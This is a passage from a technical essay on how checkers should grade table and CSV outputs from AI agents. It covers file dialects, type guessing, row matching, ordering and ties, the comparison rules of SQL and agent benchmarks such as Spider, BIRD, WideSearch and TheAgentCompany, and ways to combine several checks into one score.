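| Start of the file | With or without a byte-order mark, an invisible character that some programs add to identify the encoding |
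| End of the file | With or without a final line break |
| Quotation marks | Around every cell, or only where a cell needs them |
| Amounts | 84250.00 or 84250 |

These five choices alone allow 2⁵ = 32 different files for the tax summary. All 32 satisfy the task text, but byte equality accepts only one. Lower-case headers, semicolons between cells and other encodings add more. For example, a pound sign takes two bytes in UTF-8 and one in the older Windows-1252.

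### What the CSV format settles

CSV has no official standard. *RFC 4180* (Shafranovich, 2005), the usual reference, is a memo describing the format that most programs seemed to follow at the time. Commas separate the cells, and every row should have the same number of them. A cell that contains a comma, a line break or a quotation mark goes inside double quotes. Spaces count as part of the cell. The header and the final line break are optional.

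The memo doesn't specify how to write a number, a date or a missing value. A later draft, *Common Format and MIME Type for Comma-Separated Values (CSV) Files* (Shafranovich, 2024), lists other points on which programs differ, including blank lines, repeated column names and byte-order marks. It also requires a final line break, which the 2005 memo leaves optional. The draft expired without replacing the memo, so a task that asks only for "a valid CSV file" leaves all these choices to the agent.

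### Reading the file with declared settings

A CSV file's dialect is its combination of separator, quotation mark and similar conventions. The checker should specify the dialect and encoding it expects, because software that guesses them may rely on little evidence. For example, pandas, a Python library for working with tables, can detect the separator automatically, but it uses only the first valid row.

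This function reads the tax summary with declared settings and returns every cell as text:

```python
import csv

def read_table(path, required=("item", "amount")):
    with open(path, encoding="utf-8-sig", newline="") as file:
        reader = csv.reader(file, skipinitialspace=True, strict=True)
        rows = [row for row in reader if row]      # skip blank lines
    if not rows:
        raise ValueError("empty file")
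    header = [name.strip().casefold() for name in rows[0]]
    for name in required:
        if header.count(name) != 1:
            raise ValueError(f"{header.count(name)} columns named {name}")
    for row in rows[1:]:
        if len(row) != len(header):
            raise ValueError(f"wrong number of cells: {row}")
    return [{name: row[header.index(name)] for name in required}
            for row in rows[1:]]
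```

The encoding `utf-8-sig` reads UTF-8 with or without a byte-order mark, and `newline=""` lets the CSV reader handle all the common line endings. If an agent puts a space after each comma, the reader also needs `skipinitialspace=True`. Otherwise it treats the quotation marks in `Total, "84,250.00"` as ordinary text and splits the amount in two.

Counting the cells in each row catches a more serious problem. Suppose an agent writes `Total,£84,250` without quotation marks around the amount, and does the same in the other rows. Each row then has three cells under a two-column header. By default, pandas uses the extra first column as row labels, so it reads the total as an item called "£84" with an amount of 250, and gives no error. The file is faulty either way, but "wrong number of cells" is a much more useful message for the developer than "expected 84250, found 250".

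The function rejects files separated by semicolons, which are common in countries that use a decimal comma. It also rejects a Windows-1252 file that contains pound signs. If the task text doesn't rule these out, the checker can try a short list of permitted dialects and encodings and use the combination that produces the required columns.

### Matching the columns

A checker can match column names exactly, ignore capitalization as `read_table` does, or accept listed aliases, such as "Value" for "Amount". The tax task names its columns but doesn't mention capitalization, so ignoring it is reasonable. Aliases make more sense when the task describes a column without naming it.

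Looser matching can make two columns match the same name. The checker should then reject the file, because the choice between them is arbitrary and libraries differ in which one they keep. If a file has two columns called Amount, Python's `csv.DictReader` keeps the last one. pandas renames the second to `Amount.1`, so code that reads `Amount` gets the first. An agent that put the right figure in one column and a wrong figure in the other would pass a checker that uses one library and fail a checker that uses the other.

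*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to match column headers. The benchmark has 200 tasks in which an agent searches the web and fills in a large table. Headers can differ slightly in wording if they mean the same thing, but a table with too many or too few columns scores zero. An alias list takes more preparation than a language model but gives the same result every time.

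Column order rarely matters once the checker finds columns by name. Extra columns are harder to judge. A Notes column in the tax summary is harmless to a human reader but might break an import program. If it would break the import, the task text should include the words "only these columns".

### How type guessing causes both kinds of error

Many programs infer whether a column contains numbers, text or dates, which is convenient for analysis but risky for grading. The table shows what can happen when a checker reads both files with pandas' default settings and compares the cells.

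| Reference | Agent's file | What pandas does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account 00482 | Account 482 | Reads both as the number 482 | False positive |
| Four plain amounts | The same amounts, with only the total written as "84,250.00" | Reads the agent's whole column as text | False negative in all four rows |
| Country code NA (Namibia) | Country code NA | Reads both as missing | False negative, because a missing value doesn't equal itself |
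| Payment 10000000000000001, with a blank elsewhere in the column | Payment 10000000000000000, with the same blank | Turns both columns into floating point, where the two numbers are identical | False positive |

In the second row, one comma makes three ordinary amounts fail because the checker compares the text "61400.00" with the number 61400. In the third row, even an exact copy of the reference fails. A developer might fix that by treating two missing values as equal, but then a file that leaves Namibia's code blank would pass.

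The last row depends on how pandas handles missing values. pandas normally stores whole numbers exactly, but one missing value converts the column to floating point, which can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. *Nullable integer data type* in the pandas documentation warns that this can be a problem for identifiers.

pandas leaves dates as text unless the developer asks it to convert them. One option infers the format of each date separately, which the documentation calls "risky". With the default setting, it reads 6/2/2010 as 2 June but 13/2/2010 as 13 February, since there is no thirteenth month. It would therefore misread some of the dates in a British column, where the day comes first.

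The remedy is to read every cell as text and then convert it to the type the developer declared for its column. In pandas, the settings `dtype=str` and `keep_default_na=False` keep the cells as text when the file is read. They also protect the checker from changes in the library. Pandas 3.0 gives text columns a new default type, so a checker that tests for the old type could start rejecting correct files after an update.

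The reference file needs the same care. If a developer opens it in a spreadsheet program and saves it again, account 00482 may become 482, and every agent that keeps the leading zeros will fail.

### Giving each column its own rule

Each column needs a type and a comparison rule. In the tax summary, Item is text that must match after trimming spaces, and Amount is a number, read with `read_amount`, that must match to within one penny.

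In one WideSearch task, the agent must list every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to May 2025. Wong and colleagues tidy the text, then require an exact match for the date, tour name and country. An LLM judge compares the cities and venues, because people write these in more than one way.

A rule that suits one column can be useless in another. Jeong's table checker allows numbers to differ by 5%, which is generous but may be acceptable for the size of an airline's fleet. The checker treats years as dates. If it treated them as ordinary numbers, it would accept 1948 when the correct year was 2000.

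A blank, "NA" and 0 should count as equal only if the specification gives them the same meaning. An agent that writes 0.00 for Dividends is saying that the client received none, whereas a blank may mean that the agent never found the records.

#### What unsuitable rules cost in ELT-Bench

In ELT-Bench, agents copy data from several sources into a database and reshape it into specified tables. A table passes only if every column matches the reference. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, examined 660 columns that the original checker had rejected, all from one agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They concluded that 156 (23.6%) were correct. They call these rejections "evaluation false positives", but they are false negatives in the terms used here.

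The causes included true/false values written as 1 and 0, tiny floating-point differences, different marks for missing values, and row order. In one column, the agent gave each country's economic growth as a fraction, such as 0.0441, while the reference gave it as a percentage, 4.41. All 178 values failed, although the description asked only for a "growth rate". Fixing only the comparison script raised the number of passing tables from 46 to 61 out of 203.

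Three engineers checked a sample without knowing which columns either script had accepted. By majority vote, they agreed with the repaired script on all 20 newly accepted columns in the sample. They also checked 15 columns that both scripts had rejected, and judged seven equivalent to the reference. The sample is small, but the audit had attributed nearly all such rejections to agent errors. Either the repaired script still produces many false negatives, or the engineers were more lenient than the tasks allow.

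A checker that accepts both 0.0441 and 4.41 can't catch an answer that is actually wrong by a factor of 100. Adding "as a percentage" to the column's description would have made the expected format clear without loosening the comparison.

#### Reporting the mismatches

A checker that returns only "fail" hides this kind of pattern. It should also give the number of mismatches in each column and print the first few, as in this report on the incomplete tax summary:

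```
Amount: 2 of 4 cells differ
  Dividends   expected 8500.00    found 8000.00
  Total       expected 84250.00   found 83750.00
```

Two cells that are both £500 too low suggest a missing payment. If a whole column differs by a factor of exactly 100, the developer should check the units before assuming the agent made a mistake.

### When every cell must match

The strictest rule for a table requires every cell to match, which magnifies small faults in the checker. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects one correct cell in 1,000, and these errors occur independently. It will then reject about 18% of correct tables with 200 cells, because the chance that all 200 cells pass is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

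| Cells in the table | Correct files rejected |
|---|---|
| 8 (the tax summary) | 0.8% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 939 (the average English task in WideSearch) | 61% |
| 2,665 (the Taylor Swift table) | 93% |

To reject no more than 1% of correct 200-cell files, the checker could make only one such error in about 20,000 cells.

The 18% figure assumes that false mismatches are independent. In practice, they tend to come in groups, as when a percentage format causes a mismatch in every cell of a column. If they always affected every cell in a file at once, the same average rate of one in 1,000 would reject only 0.1% of correct files. The 18% is close to the worst case of 20%. A developer can measure how often a particular checker rejects correct files by running it on correct files written in different ways.

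Allowing a few mismatched cells per file is no better than allowing a few character edits. If a forgotten £500 dividend makes two cells wrong in a 200-cell table, a 1% limit would still accept the file.

#### Scoring cells instead of whole tables

Cell-level scores are much less sensitive to a single mismatch. The incomplete tax summary fails a whole-file comparison, but it scores 50% by row (two of four correct) and 75% by cell (six of eight correct).

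The 75% score overstates how well the agent did, because four of the six correct cells are item names that it could copy from the task text. An agent that wrote only those names and left every amount blank would score 50%. Jeong avoids this by scoring the row names separately from the other cells.

In WideSearch, the best system in 2025 completed 5.1% of the tables perfectly, but its cell-level score was 57.3%. People working alone completed 20% of the tables they tried and scored 82.4% on cells. The systems found much of the information, but so few of their tables were perfect that a user could almost never rely on one without checking it.

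Some of the gap could come from the checker, whose verdicts on individual cells agreed with human ones 98% of the time. If just a tenth of the disagreements were correct cells that the checker rejected, scattered at random, it would wrongly reject 0.2% of cells. That would be enough to reject about 85% of perfect English tables of average length. The real rate of false rejections is probably much lower, since Wong and colleagues report that groups of people who check each other's work can pass almost every task.

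### What sampling a large file can miss

*AIDABench*, by Yang, Lei and colleagues (2026), has 603 data-analysis tasks, and 43% of them ask for a file, usually a spreadsheet. An LLM agent grades these files by writing and running comparison code. If the task specifies an exact structure, the grader fails any file that departs from it. Otherwise it ignores extra columns, the order of rows and columns, differences in how missing values are marked, and numeric differences of up to 0.000001.

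One task shows why the strict mode is useful. It required a table with exactly three columns: a child's ID, the name of an indicator and the result. A model gave each indicator its own column instead. A program that expects three columns couldn't use that table, though a person might find it easier to read.

The grader may compare every row if a sheet has fewer than about 200. For larger sheets, its instructions tell it to compare 30 rows each from the start, middle and end, and 30 chosen at random, which makes 120 in all. In a sheet of 10,000 rows, this sample can easily miss an error:

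| Wrong rows | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| One, anywhere in the sheet | 1.2% |
| 100, scattered at random | 70% |
| 100 in a block, away from the start, middle and end | 26% |

Blocks of wrong rows are quite likely in practice, for example when an agent mishandles one month's records or one of several input files.

Sampling can also cause false negatives. If the agent sorted the rows differently, as the tolerant mode allows, the first 30 rows of the two files may share no rows. The grader has to put both files in the same order before it takes the sample.

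Yang and colleagues partly make up for the gaps with a final stage that checks properties the task depends on, such as filters, duplicates and column totals. A total covers every row, so it can reveal a single wrong amount that the sample missed, but not a wrong name or two errors that cancel out. The grader agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time, but that overall rate doesn't show how well it does on large sheets.

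An ordinary program has little reason to sample, since comparing 10,000 rows takes it a second or so.

### Checking the structure but not the values

Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, found that instructions written by a language model didn't reliably help other models with data tasks. In 14 of the 56 tasks, the model had to clean a CSV file, and a program graded the result in one of two ways.

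The exact mode compares the values in each row. It ignores column order but is case-sensitive. The structural mode checks that the expected columns are present, the number of rows is right, no cells are empty and dates follow the required format. The structural mode is useful when a task has many acceptable answers, but it does little to verify that the data are right. The incomplete tax summary would pass a structural check, since it has two columns, four rows and no blanks.

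To see whether the strict checks were failing models for formatting alone, Huang also reviewed the checker's messages wherever a model passed a task under one set of instructions and failed it under another. According to the paper, these failures reflected real errors, such as filling in missing values by the wrong method.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the review could find only failures that occurred under some instructions and not others. If a checker always rejects a correct format, the task fails under all the instructions and is left out of the review. Eleven of the 56 tasks had pass rates below 30% without any added instructions, and the checkers for some of them could have this fault.

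Huang also counts some formatting errors as "real". One task told the model to replace missing ports with "Unknown", but the added instructions recommended "UNKNOWN". Huang treats the wrong capitals as a substantive error, which is fair because the task gave the exact word. In a later experiment, he told models to follow the task whenever it conflicted with the added instructions. This caused eight new failures, mostly errors in format or in following output instructions.

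## Matching rows and deciding whether their order counts

Column rules specify how to compare two cells, but the checker must first match each submitted row to a reference row. In the reordered tax summary, Total comes first, so a checker that matches rows by position compares the Total of £84,250 with the reference's Income of £61,400. It fails all four rows, even though the file is correct.

### When row order is a requirement

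Order counts if the task asks for a sorted, ranked or chronological result, or if a later program reads the rows by position. Otherwise the checker should ignore it. Here is the rule applied to some possible requests:

| Request | Does order count? |
|---|---|
| One row each for Income, Gains, Dividends and Total | No |
| All dividends, largest first | Yes |
| All payments in date order | Yes |
| The five shares that paid the most | No |
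| A summary for a program that takes the last row as the total | Yes, if the task text says "put Total last" |

The five shares are the least obvious case. The agent has to rank the shares to find the top five, but the request only requires it to identify them. A developer who wants them ranked should add "in descending order".

You can't tell from the order of rows in the reference file whether order counts. If the file came from a database query that didn't sort its results, the rows may be in whatever order the database returned them.

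When writing a task, it helps to record whether row order counts. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) includes results on GISA, a benchmark of 373 search questions that classifies answers as single items, sets, lists or tables. A checker can use a declared type like this to determine whether to compare order.

WideSearch breaks the rule in its Taylor Swift task. The prompt asks for the concerts "in chronological order from earliest to latest", but the grading method Wong and colleagues describe pairs rows by date and does not check their order. An agent could shuffle all 533 concerts and still get full marks. The order may not matter much, since a reader can sort a table in seconds, but then the prompt should not ask for it.

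### Ties

If two rows have equal values in the column that determines the order, either may come first unless the task specifies a tie-break. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 2,225 data-analysis questions grouped into 68 long sessions. Its LLM judge must check both the items in a ranking and their order, but must accept any order among items with exactly the same value. The judge considers the ranking only if the question requires one.

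In a blind audit of 450 verdicts, people agreed with the judge 93.1% of the time. That figure covers all kinds of answers, so agreement on ties may be higher or lower.

A program can apply the rule without a judge. Suppose the reference ranks four dividends: Birch £60.00, Acme £42.50, Cedar £42.50 and Dale £12.00. The checker requires Birch first, then Acme and Cedar in either order, then Dale.

Ties at a cut-off are harder, because more than one set of rows can be correct. If the task asks for the two largest dividends, and Acme and Cedar tie for second behind Birch, then Birch with Acme and Birch with Cedar are both right. The developer can store both answers or tell the agent to include every tied row. *SPARQLing Database Queries from Intermediate Question Decompositions* (2021) handles the simplest case, where a query sorts its results and keeps only the top one. Its checker tests whether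 that row appears anywhere in the other query's output. For longer sorted results, the checker lets rows with identical sort values swap places.

Calculated values can also be nearly tied. If two averages differ by a billionth, floating-point error can put them in either order, so the checker should treat values within the numeric tolerance as tied.

### Positions, sets and multisets

Suppose the reference has three dividend payments, two of which are identical: Acme £42.50, Acme £42.50 and Birch £60.00. The task doesn't specify an order. The table shows three ways to compare the rows.

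| Submission | By position | As sets | As multisets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch, Acme, Acme | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Acme, Birch | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Acme, Birch, Birch | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Only the first submission is correct, but comparing rows by position rejects it. A set records which rows occur but not how often, so comparing the rows as sets accepts all three submissions, including one that is missing a payment. Also checking the number of rows would catch the missing payment but not the last submission, which has the expected three rows but repeats the wrong one.

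Comparing rows as multisets ignores their order but counts repetitions, so it suits tasks where order doesn't matter. In Python, this is `Counter(reference) == Counter(submitted)`. DataSpace (Li et al.) requires an identical sequence of rows for order-sensitive tasks and compares multisets for the rest.

Multiset comparison only matches rows that are identical after normalisation, so it can't apply a tolerance. Rounding the numbers first doesn't solve this, because numbers that are almost equal can round to different values. To two decimals, 1.0049 becomes 1.00 and 1.0051 becomes 1.01, although they differ by only 0.0002.

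### Pairing rows by a key column

If one column identifies each row, the checker can use it as a key to pair the rows and then apply the ordinary cell rules, including tolerances. In the tax summary, the key is Item. Some tables need a composite key made of several columns. For example, Jeong describes tables with one row per team per season, where neither the team nor the season alone identifies a row.

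Keys, like column names, should be unique in both the submission and the reference. Otherwise an agent could include two Dividends rows with different amounts. The checker should also fail a submission if a key appears in only one of the two tables, because then a row is missing or doesn't belong.

Wong and colleagues choose the key for each WideSearch table in advance and show the agent the expected form in an example. Before the rows are paired, a language model matches the agent's names in the key columns to those in the reference. Without this step, a correct row with a differently written name would count as two errors, a missing row and an extra row.

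WideSearch then reports scores for rows and for cells, both based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of submitted rows that are correct, and recall is the share of reference rows that the agent got right. The F1 score combines them:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

An agent that submits three of the tax summary's four rows, all correct, has a precision of 100%, a recall of 75% and an F1 score of about 86%. A row counts only if every cell in it is right, so row scores are lower than cell scores:

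| WideSearch result | Cell F1 | Row F1 |
|---|---|---|
| System with the most perfect tables in 2025 | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| *SearchOS-V1* (2026) | 80.3% | 56.5% |
| People working alone (20 questions) | 82.4% | 69.2% |

*SearchOS-V1* nearly matches people on cells but is about 13 points behind on rows, although the human sample is small. Its errors seem to cluster. The median WideSearch table has six columns, so if about 20% of cells were wrong at random, only about 27% of rows would be fully correct. Missing rows probably explain some of the clustering, since each one loses all its cells.

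### Matching rows when numbers may differ slightly

Without a key, a common method is to sort both tables and compare them by position. This works if the rows are identical after normalisation, but it can fail when there is a tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.002:

```
Reference:           (1.000, B), (1.001, A)
Submission:          (1.001, B), (1.000, A)

Reference, sorted:   (1.000, B), (1.001, A)
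Submission, sorted:  (1.000, A), (1.001, B)
```

The submission is correct because each letter's number is within 0.001 of its reference value. But that small difference reverses the sorted order, so the checker compares B with A and fails both rows.

Sorting by the letter first would fix this example. More generally, the checker can group the rows by the columns that must match exactly, then sort by number within each group. This is safe with only one approximate numeric column, because if any pairing keeps every number within a fixed tolerance, pairing the numbers in sorted order does too. With two or more approximate columns, rows can still be paired wrongly, because small errors in the column sorted first can change the row order.

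Another common method takes each reference row in turn and pairs it with the first unused row that is close enough. This is called greedy pairing, and it can use up a row that a later one needs. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, the reference values are 1.00 and 1.10, and the submission has 1.05 and 0.95:

| Reference | Greedy pairing | Difference | Best pairing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
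| 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.15 (fail) | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Choosing the nearest value instead of the first doesn't reliably help, since 1.05 and 0.95 are equally close to 1.00.

Optimal one-to-one matching avoids the problem by revising earlier pairs. In the function below, `same` is whatever rule decides that two rows agree:

```python
def rows_match(reference, submitted, same):
    if len(reference) != len(submitted):
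        return False
    partner = {}                    # submitted row -> reference row

    def place(r, tried):
        for s in range(len(submitted)):
            if s not in tried and same(reference[r], submitted[s]):
                tried.add(s)
                if s not in partner or place(partner[s], tried):
                    partner[s] = r
                    return True
        return False

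    return all(place(r, set()) for r in range(len(reference)))
```

The function first pairs 1.00 with 1.05. But 1.10 can only be paired with 1.05, so the function pairs 1.00 with 0.95 instead and passes the table. It returns "fail" only if no complete pairing exists.

This method is slow on large tables, since two tables of 10,000 rows have 100 million possible pairs. Long chains of revisions can also exceed Python's recursion limit. Grouping the rows first by the columns that must match exactly usually leaves only small groups to match. For large groups, a library function for bipartite matching is better than this short version.

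### Checking the rows and the sorting separately

When order counts, it is best to run two checks. One ignores order and tests whether the rows are right, and the other tests whether the required column is sorted. Suppose a task asks for dividends from largest to smallest:

| Submission | Right rows? | Sorted? |
|---|---|---|
| Birch 60.00, Acme 42.50, Dale 12.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Dale 12.00, Acme 42.50, Birch 60.00 | Yes | No |
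| Acme 60.00, Birch 42.50, Dale 12.00 | No | Yes |

In the last submission, the agent sorted the amounts without moving the names, so a sort check alone would pass it. The separate results also show the developer what went wrong, whereas a comparison by position would report mismatched cells in both faulty submissions.

In *PlanCompiler*, Harikumar (2026) added a sort check after finding that wrong output had passed. In that system, a language model chooses ready-made steps, such as loading, filtering and sorting, and a program assembles them into a data pipeline. The sorting step had a default direction, so a pipeline could sort in ascending order when the task required descending order. It could still pass because the checker only looked for the expected column.

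Harikumar made the sort direction a required setting and added a check that the named column is sorted that way. The check allows ties and skips missing values, so an entirely blank column would count as sorted. The benchmark's other file checks cover only the file's existence, column names and row count, so a sorted column of wrong amounts could also pass.

The grader in Yang and colleagues' AIDABench can also ignore row order when comparing values and test the sorting later. That later stage also checks how the agent removed duplicates. If the task says to keep the first of several records for a customer, the order of the input determines which record is correct, even if the order of the output doesn't matter.

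A sort check that allows for near-ties by letting each value fall up to 0.1 below the previous one would accept 1.00, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 as ascending. Comparing each value with the highest so far catches the decline, because 0.85 is more than 0.1 below 1.00.

### How database-query benchmarks compare results

Database-query benchmarks have dealt with these choices for years. They test how well a model turns an English question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Different queries can be equally correct, so the checker usually runs the model's query and a reference query and compares the resulting tables. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the tables match.

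Three of the best-known benchmarks, Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0, use different rules:

| | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row order | Counts if the reference query contains "order by" | Ignored | Set for each task |
| Repeated rows | Count | Ignored | Count |
| Column order | Ignored | Counts | Ignored |
| Extra columns | Fail | Fail | Allowed |

#### Spider

Spider's rules appear in a copy of its evaluation code that vejvarm (2024) extended to other query languages. If the reference query contains the words "order by", the checker requires the rows to be in the same order. Otherwise it compares the rows as multisets.

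That is a rough guide to what the question asked. A reference query for "Which three clients have the largest portfolios?" will probably sort the clients and keep the top three. If the model's query returns the same three in alphabetical order, it fails, although the question didn't ask for a ranking. According to a comment in the code, queries may sort only to find a maximum or minimum, but such results mostly have a single row. The code also doesn't allow for ties, so a correct query that orders tied rows differently can fail.

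The keyword DISTINCT removes repeated rows from a query's results. By default, the code deletes it from both queries before running them, so a model that should have removed duplicates and didn't can still pass, even though the comparison counts how many times each row appears.

#### BIRD

*MAG-SQL* (Xie, Wu and Zhou, 2024), a system for writing SQL queries, includes a copy of BIRD's evaluation script, which marks a result correct if `set(predicted_res) == set(ground_truth_res)`. Sets ignore order, so the script accepts a ranking in reverse, the error that led Harikumar to add a sort check. Sets also drop duplicates, so it accepts one payment of £42.50 when the correct result has 200 identical ones.

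The line requires columns to be in the same order, and a comment above it reads "todo: this should permute column order!" So a model fails if it returns amount and then name instead of name and then amount, even if the question didn't specify an order.

Published descriptions of the metric disagree about row order. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes comparing results as unordered sets and says this is consistent with BIRD's official procedure. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) says that any difference in row order scores zero, which the script contradicts. On column order, *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) confirms that it counts in BIRD but not in Spider. Anyone who relies on a benchmark's treatment of order should read the code.

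#### Spider 2.0

*Spider 2.0* (2024) specifies for each task whether to ignore row order and which reference columns to compare. A task can also have several accepted answers, which is useful for ties at a cut-off. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), which builds on a version of the benchmark, matches columns by their contents, allows numbers to differ by 0.01 and ignores extra columns. For a question about which day had the fastest growth in Covid-19 cases, its checker is set to compare only the first column.

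Deciding for each task whether row order counts follows the question more closely than searching for "order by", though someone has to get each setting right. Allowing extra columns is more doubtful. It avoids failing a model for adding a harmless client number, but a model unsure whether to report gross or net income could return both and pass.

A checker that matches columns by content can also accept wrong answers if it ignores row order and compares each column separately. For example, it will accept a tax summary that swaps the amounts for Income and Gains, because each column still contains the same values. Spider's code and DataSpace avoid this by rearranging whole rows in the same way before comparing them.

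#### How often the verdicts are wrong

*FLEX* (2024) tests how well execution accuracy agrees with human experts on Spider and BIRD. Cohen's kappa with the experts was 0.62 for execution accuracy and 0.87 for an LLM judge with detailed instructions. When the judge replaced execution accuracy, models' scores rose by more than 2.6 points on average and their rankings changed substantially.

These figures include errors from every cause, so they don't show how many come from the row-matching rules. *FLEX* attributes the low scores under execution accuracy mainly to poor annotation, such as faulty reference queries, which no row-matching method can fix. False positives often occur because a wrong query happens to return the right result on the test data. Spider's code reduces these by running the generated and reference queries on several databases and requiring their results to match on all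 of them.

In October 2025, XLANG Lab announced on its *Spider 2.0* page that it had fixed a problem in its evaluation code and updated the affected leaderboard scores, so older published scores may be out of date.

### Relaxing the rules one at a time

When a strict table checker fails nearly everything, a developer can relax one rule at a time and see which verdicts change. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics*, using 30 tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs to transform tables and its own tests for them. In the most elaborate of three set-ups, all 30 programs passed those tests, but none produced the reference table.

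The main comparison required matching column names, data types and column order, and compared the rows as multisets. The most common visible fault was a wrong column name, in 15 of the 30 tasks. Some of the names were impossible to infer from the task text, so the checker could have been rejecting correct work. The researchers therefore relaxed the comparison in steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
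| Exact comparison | None of the 30 tables matched |
| Ignore differences in column names | Two genuine matches |
| Convert numbers to one type | No further genuine matches |
| Sort the rows | No further genuine matches |

After all the steps, 27 of the 30 tables still failed. One of the three that passed was not a genuine match, because the program had returned 100 rows in the original run but only 94 when the researchers reran it. Most of the tables with wrong column names also had other errors, so requiring exact names had caused few otherwise correct tables to fail.

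The study can't show how often row order causes false negatives, because its main comparison ignored row order. It also didn't check row order in tasks that required a specific order, so a matching table might have been sorted wrongly.

Liu and colleagues also tested the checker on 57 tables with known verdicts. It accepted all 33 unchanged reference tables and three tables with shuffled rows. It rejected all 21 tables with a deliberate fault, including three with a deleted row and three with a repeated row. BIRD's set comparison would have accepted the three tables with a repeated row.

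## Combining the checks into one verdict

A tax summary can have the right columns but a wrong total, or it can be correct but saved in the wrong folder. A checker therefore usually runs several comparisons on each deliverable, and the developer must decide how to combine the results.

### A complete evaluator for a tax summary

Milsom's checker for a year-end tax summary shows how to combine checks into one verdict. The tax summary is one of 12 wealth-management tasks that extend *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 175 tasks set in an imaginary software company. In the original benchmark, the agent uses a file store, a chat program and a project tracker, and can ask colleagues played by a language model for help. Milsom added a client database and financial records.

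In the tax task, the agent reads a client's income, gains and dividends from three files and fills in a report template. After it finishes, the checker awards one point for each of these checks:

1. The log of the agent's actions shows that it opened all three source files in the right client's folder.
2. The totals in the report match totals that the checker calculates from the source files, to within 0.000001.
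3. The report is at the specified path.
4. The columns are exactly Section, Item and Amount (£), no placeholder "x" remains from the template, and every amount matches a regex for two decimal places.

The second check recalculates the totals because a stored total would become wrong as soon as someone edited the client's records. The same code can also grade the task for another client. The agent saves its report in the same file store as the source files, so if it changed a source file, it would also change the reference. Recalculating from a copy that the agent can't edit is safer.

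Row order doesn't matter because the checker selects the rows whose Section is "Summary" and looks up each one by its Item.

The four points are not independent. A report saved under the wrong name would probably fail the second and fourth checks as well as the third, because the checker would have no report to read. But a report whose only error is a missing dividend gets three of the four points. Milsom also counts how many tasks an agent "resolved", which requires every check to pass, and the report with the missing dividend is a failure only by that measure.

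#### Crediting an earlier step

The first check, whether the agent opened the source files, can miss a legitimate route to the data, such as reading a local copy of the files. Milsom's scoring awards that point anyway if the final report is fully correct. According to Xu and colleagues, TheAgentCompany similarly gives full credit for a correct deliverable even if the evaluator misjudged an intermediate step.

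This removes a false negative, but the extra credit has to depend on the values in the report. The last check in the tax task covers only the format, so giving extra credit whenever it passes would reward well-formatted wrong answers. The rule is also unsuitable for tasks that require a particular method, since an agent could have copied correct totals from an old report.

### Different checks for different outputs

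Milsom uses the same few methods across all 12 tasks:

| Output | How the checker grades it |
|---|---|
| Text file | Looks at the specified path and applies a strict regex |
| Number | Recalculates it and requires equality for whole numbers, or a small tolerance for currency and percentages |
| CSV file | Checks the columns and compares the values with recalculated ones, ignoring row order unless the task specifies it |
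| Change in another program | Reads the program's final state, for example whether an issue in the project tracker is marked as done |
| Chat message | Asks an LLM judge a yes/no question about the conversation |

One deliverable can need several of these, as the one-line net-worth note does.

Chat messages are the only outputs that go to an LLM judge, and some of them don't need one. In one task, the agent must tell a colleague whether their savings cover six months of expenses, in the form "Status: PASS/FAIL, Coverage ratio: <number>". Milsom mentions regexes as a backup for the judge, but here a regex could run first and, with a numeric comparison, grade the message completely.

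### What Milsom's experiment can and can't show

Milsom ran an agent based on GPT-4o on TheAgentCompany's 12 original finance tasks and on the 12 new ones. The new tasks came in two versions, one with brief instructions and one that specified sources, paths and formats.

| | Original tasks | New tasks, brief instructions | New tasks, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints passed | 8 of 54 (14.8%) | 24 of 49 (49.0%) | 34 of 49 (69.4%) |
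| Tasks resolved | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Milsom credits better checkpoints and evaluation for the rise from 14.8% to 49.0%, and argues that the new tasks are not simply easier. The agent took about the same number of steps on both sets.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the tasks, the data and the checkers all changed together. On the original tasks, the agent often failed to get past the file store's login page and never saw the data. For the new tasks, Milsom also put copies of the files in the agent's workspace, so it could do the calculations even when the login failed. These copies would raise the score under almost any checker. Such effects can be large: in the last column, more detailed instructions added 20 percentage points on the same 49 checkpoints.

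A fairer test would grade the same saved deliverables with both the old and new checkers. Milsom didn't do this, and didn't measure false-positive or false-negative rates for either set of checkers. The new checkers are well designed in several ways, but the scores don't show that they grade more accurately.

The documentation for Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, a version of the benchmark that runs in Inspect, says that many of the original scorers have faults, such as string matching that fails correct answers over minor formatting. It offers alternative scoring for the affected tasks but doesn't estimate how often the originals were wrong.

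### Passing everything, adding points or using gates

There are three common ways to combine checks. The strictest requires all of them to pass. Another gives each check a weight and adds up the points. A third also adds up points, but sets the whole score to zero if any of certain checks, called gates, fails.

Suppose the checker for the example tax summary gives 10% for the file name and location, 10% for the column and row names, and 20% for each of the four amounts. If no file has the required name, the checker grades the only other CSV file in the folder, so a misnamed file can still earn points for its content.

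| Submission | All must pass | Weighted points | Points, with the amounts as gates | Points, with the file name as a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Pass | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered file | Pass | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pound-sign file | Pass | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Incomplete file | Fail | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Misnamed file | Fail | 90% | 90% | 0% |

Every rule gives the three correct files full marks, because the underlying comparisons already ignore harmless differences. The choice of rule affects only the scores of the two faulty files, which the two gates rank in opposite orders.

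#### When partial credit is useful

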